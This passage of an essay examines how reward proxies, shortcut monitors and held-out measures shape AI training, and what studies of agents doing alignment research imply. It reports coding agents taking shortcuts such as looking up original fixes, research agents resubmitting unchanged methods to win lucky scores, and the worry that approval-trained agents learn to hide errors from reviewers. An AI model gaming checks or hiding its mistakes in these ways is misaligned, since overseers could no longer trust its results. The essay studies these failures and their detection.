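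The result helps with qualities that a developer can score but can't include in a proxy all at once. It helps less with a quality she can never score. If no proxy could include well-being, for example, she could only monitor well-being herself and switch the system off in time.

### Rebuilding the check for coding agents

Alibaba's Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward stays effective as a model becomes more capable. The team tried four ways of judging coding agents.

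Agents repairing existing projects earned a reward by passing tests. The team added a monitor that examined each whole attempt and penalized shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. At intervals during training, an AI reviewer searched recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

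| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model passed fewer tests, but far more of its passes were free of flagged shortcuts. This result may be too favourable, because the monitor that supplied the penalty also identified the shortcuts in the evaluation, so any shortcut it missed would count as a legitimate pass.

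For websites, the team began with a judge that read the code and looked at screenshots. Models learned to write longer and longer code to get higher scores from it. The team then used a judge that watched a browser click buttons and fill in forms. Training against this judge gave higher test scores without making the code longer. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning a model on answers the judge had selected raised the model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

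The team also learned from the reactions of senior engineers who used a coding assistant in their daily work. Users can object to faults that nobody thought to put in a rubric. A language model labelled their replies, apart from those that only set a task, as negative (20.0%), positive (3.5%) or neutral (76.6%). Training then made the assistant less likely to produce the kind of work that drew complaints. It solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 54.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. On problems that the models failed to solve, a model judge rated its communication 26.5% higher.

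For programs written from scratch, an AI evaluator wrote and ran its own tests, and the team used its scores to select training examples. Training on the 9,139 selected examples gave a benchmark score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a random sample. Training for longer on all 19,050 examples gave 24.8, so more data could make up for the lack of an evaluator.

These experiments show that better checks can help, but not that every fixed reward eventually fails. The main comparison is between an updated monitor and no monitor, so it can't show how much the updates contributed. The team also acknowledges that its pass/fail rewards can't distinguish a fix for a bug's cause from a workaround that hides the symptom.

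### Giving the unscored work to someone else

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest grouping tasks into jobs by how easily an employer can measure them. In their model, an employer divides many small tasks between two identical workers. The best arrangement gives one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong bonuses, and gives the other the hardest to measure, with weaker bonuses and a lighter workload. A strong bonus then can't draw effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks, because the worker who receives it doesn't do them. For example, a school could pay one teacher a bonus for teaching basic skills and another a salary for teaching reasoning.

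A developer could apply the same idea to the import function. A person, or a model not trained on tests, would decide whether the project needs the function, where it belongs and which date parser it should use. A model trained on tests would then write the code. Training the coding model, however heavily, would not change the judgment of whoever made the design decisions.

Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that an employer can't always separate producing output from maintaining its quality. For example, the model that writes the import function still chooses variable names and arranges each loop. Their analysis also assumes that all tasks compete for attention. If writing code teaches a model which designs work, separating design from coding would lose that benefit.

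Kim and Lee similarly propose training one model to solve mathematics problems and another to explain the solutions. Some evidence from code is discouraging. Kadam found that planning first or asking a second model for a review rarely beat choosing the best of four answers. But those experiments used models that were already trained, so they don't show what would happen if developers trained one model to design programs and another to write them, each with a different reward.

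Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can also restrict competing activities when she can't measure performance well. Similarly, a developer could let an agent edit only the import module, so that it can't alter the shared date parser to pass a test.

### Using an unrewarded measure to decide when to stop

A held-out measure can show a developer that training has begun to do damage. In the unmonitored run in *The Verification Horizon*, the share of attempts that passed without a flagged shortcut fell sharply late in training, while the overall pass rate stayed high. A developer who watched only the pass rate would have had no reason to stop. If she had also tracked passes without flagged shortcuts, she could have kept an earlier version of the model.

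To assess design, she could ask experts to rate functions from several stages of training without telling them which stage each came from. She would use the ratings only to decide when to stop training, and keep them out of the reward. Stopping gives up any later improvement on the check, and it can't make the design better than the best version that training has already produced.

Expert review also needs a large sample. Suppose experts consider about half of the functions well designed. If they review 100 functions from each of two stages, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 7 points, so they could easily miss a fall from 50% to 44%. Reviewing 1,250 functions from each stage would reduce the standard error to 2 points. Comparing functions written for the same requests could reduce the number needed.

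### Why repeated selection wears out the measure

Developers who use a measure to choose among training runs are optimizing for it, even if it never enters the reward. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good models and has experts rate them, and each model's average rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 20 ratings will be about 9 points too high on average.

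If the models' true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, choosing the highest-rated model helps. Its rating will be about 13 points above the group average, but its true quality will be only about 7 points above. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

More reviews reduce random errors but not the experts' shared biases. If the experts overrate code with many comments, the developer will tend to keep the runs that produced such code, although she never rewarded comments. Choosing the best-rated of 20 runs can make a hidden fault up to 20 times as likely as in a run chosen at random. If she starts another 20 runs from the chosen one and selects again, the limit rises to 400 times.

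Choosing the stage of training with the highest rating has the same effect. A developer can therefore use one set of tasks and reviewers to decide when to stop training and save another for rating the chosen model. If she is disappointed with that rating and trains the model again, she will need new tasks and reviewers for the next final rating.

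## What does this mean for delegating research to AI?

Suppose an AI company asks an agent to find a training method that makes its next model less deceptive. The agent can run hundreds of experiments and compare the resulting models on a benchmark for deception. Someone must also make judgments that no program scores: whether the benchmark covers the kinds of deception that matter, whether a better score means the model is more honest, and whether a different question would have been a better use of the time.

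This is an example of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The argument for worrying about delegating such research to AI has three premises:

- Research has a part that people can measure, such as experiments run and benchmark gains, and a part that rests on judgment.
- Training improves the measurable part faster.
- People rely on the output without seeing how weak the judgment behind it is.

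If all three are true, a company could receive more and more competent-looking research while its conclusions became no more reliable. A wrong conclusion about safety could lead the company to release a dangerous model.

### Christiano on getting what we can measure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He warned that as machine learning makes people better at reaching goals they can measure, the world could slide gradually into disaster. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, whose author doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, summarizes the reasoning as follows. Easily measured goals are easier to optimize than other goals, and machine learning makes this difference much larger. As AI becomes more powerful, it pursues the measurable goals well past the point where they match what people want,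 as the content recommender did in the earlier example.

In the comments on the post, Christiano explained why people might not notice. He expected developers to prevent obvious disasters, for example by training systems to act in ways that look acceptable on video. The videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because seeing the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for people.

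Wei Dai replied that AI could go wrong in many other ways, so one scenario may not cover most of the risk. Carl Shulman thought that a partial loss of control wouldn't last. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation by websites that maximize clicks. If they had already lost the power to do so, he expected them to lose nearly all control. Shulman's hopeful outcome requires AI to do alignment research well, including the parts that people can't score, which is the ability in question here.

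### Carlsmith on research that is hard to evaluate

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number go up" work, people use a metric to see whether something improved. In normal science, they test ideas against data or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because other scientists could test its predictions.

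Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. He worries more about conceptual work, such as identifying new threats or making the case that a system is safe. He proposes using automated experimental research to improve how people evaluate conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.

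Some readers objected that nobody can separate the two parts so neatly. In a discussion of the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter described two published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would probably give the same two figures. The commenter believed that one experiment didn't measure what the researchers thought it did, and that only conceptual thinking would lead anyone to suspect this.

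Carlsmith agreed that normal science needs such thinking, but his categories depend on how people can evaluate a claim, and once someone suggests the mistake, further experiments can test it. The commenter answered that a person can usually verify a missing idea that an AI system points out, but can't verify its report that nothing is missing. This is a serious problem for training, because developers can reward a model for finding flaws but can't penalize it for missing flaws that nobody knows about. Unscored judgment therefore matters even in experimental research, including research that ends in a benchmark score.

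### Agents with open questions

Two studies from 2026 used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, for very different research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data.

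Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

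Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' early ideas, but gave up on them after small tests. The agent studying personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that the kind of detector it had sought could not exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this inference "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

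Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them, so the poor papers came from weak judgment rather than cheating. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software showed many of the same faults.

### Agents with a score to improve

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users and invented claims. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train a small open model, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark,

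closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a perfect score is 1, a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark. A method that closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 8% on another would score 20%, compared with 29% under an ordinary average. A method must improve every benchmark to score above zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

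On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods reduced bad behaviour in almost all of a separate set of automated conversations designed to provoke it, and they also helped with models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, allowing up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people submitted one. The comparison favored the agents, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score is also probably too high, because it was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

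In another test, 30 groups of agents started from a human idea and 30 chose their own direction, with similar results. Both kinds of group still relied on human judgment, because people had already chosen the problems, the benchmarks and the rules. Choosing several varied benchmarks was important, because when agents optimized only one, their improvements didn't generalize.

### What the contrast supports

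| | Known problems | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Cases | 10 | 2 |
| Feedback during the work | A score for each method | Written AI reviews |
| Standard for success | Better than the untrained model | Good enough for a leading conference |
| Result | Success on all 10 | Both papers rejected |

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast. The results fit the view that current agents do much better when they can use a score to see which attempts worked. With a score, an agent can make 150 attempts and keep the best, which it can't do reliably if it doesn't know which of its ideas are good.

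The two studies had very different standards for success. In tests on flattery, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. That counts as an improvement over the untrained model, but the researchers who graded the papers might not have found it interesting enough to publish. Their agents also used different software and worked on different kinds of task.

Two questions are too few to represent AI research in general. The authors who graded the papers knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. One member of that team was also an author of one of the original papers. The more favourable study has three authors, two of whom work with Anthropic, which makes Claude.

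Both studies also tested a finished model. They are evidence of a gap between measurable work and judgment, but they don't show that training on checks caused the gap or that it is growing.

### Will judgment catch up?

The usual objection to the second premise is that judgment will improve as models become more capable. Carlsmith points out that companies have strong reasons to improve it, because they also want AI to do biology, design products and plan business strategy, none of which a simple metric can fully score. Training on one kind of task can also improve performance on others, as Huan and colleagues found when they rewarded models only for correct mathematics.

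Kirgis and colleagues have some evidence for this view. In trial runs on the same questions without extended reasoning, the agents reviewed the literature less well and wrote much worse papers. However, the main failures appeared with and without extended reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on one of these failures by finding data with real changes over time or setting, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

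The agents also recognized many of their own mistakes. They set up AI reviewers, which never accepted a draft in 15 rounds and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. If such reviews are reliable, developers could use them as a reward. But all the drafts were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The reviewers were also too lenient, usually giving a weak rejection to papers that the human authors firmly rejected.

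Models might instead learn judgment from later outcomes. A researcher who chooses a poor question may eventually find that nobody can use the answer, and a model could in principle train on the same information. Carlsmith notes that these outcomes arrive slowly and provide few examples. As a substitute, developers could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still grade, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems people can't grade.

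Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, object that nobody can directly confirm such a prediction unless they can evaluate the hardest problems. They also argue that safety research can't always wait for outcomes, because a company might discover its mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.

Progress may be easier to judge in capabilities research than in alignment research. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that a company can ultimately measure capabilities progress by revenue, and can try again after a failure. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate. Simon Lermen's *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* makes the stronger claim that automation will speed up capabilities more than alignment. The two 2026 studies can't test this claim, because neither tracked both kinds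 of research over time.

### Would people notice weak judgment?

In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the graders saw the weaknesses clearly, which counts against the third premise. But they had spent months on the same questions. A company that delegates research to save time will often have no one who knows the subject that well.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect errors to become harder to see, for two reasons that are arguments rather than measured results. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid mistakes that people notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that the task is an evaluation.

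Even correct studies can mislead someone who combines them badly. Suppose a company thinks a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. It runs ten studies, and the model passes them all. A safe model always passes each study, while an unsafe model passes each one half the time. If the studies are independent, an unsafe model had a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to about 0.1%. If the studies share an assumption that makes a model pass either all of them or none, they provide no more evidence than one study, and the probability falls only to 33%. Agents built on the same model could produce many such studies quickly, and a reader might not notice what they have in common.

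People make these mistakes too, and experiments have often corrected them. Physicists widely believed in the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. Carlsmith thinks such mistakes are unusually easy to correct in alignment research, because researchers can inspect a model's internals and repeat experiments quickly. This helps most with questions about models they can safely test.

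Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find. Their agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them, so each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before seeing the result. Another model compared that paper with the agent's code. A separate automated check found cheating in 39 cases, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. These safeguards make the work easier to inspect, but people still have to decide whether the benchmarks measure the right thing.
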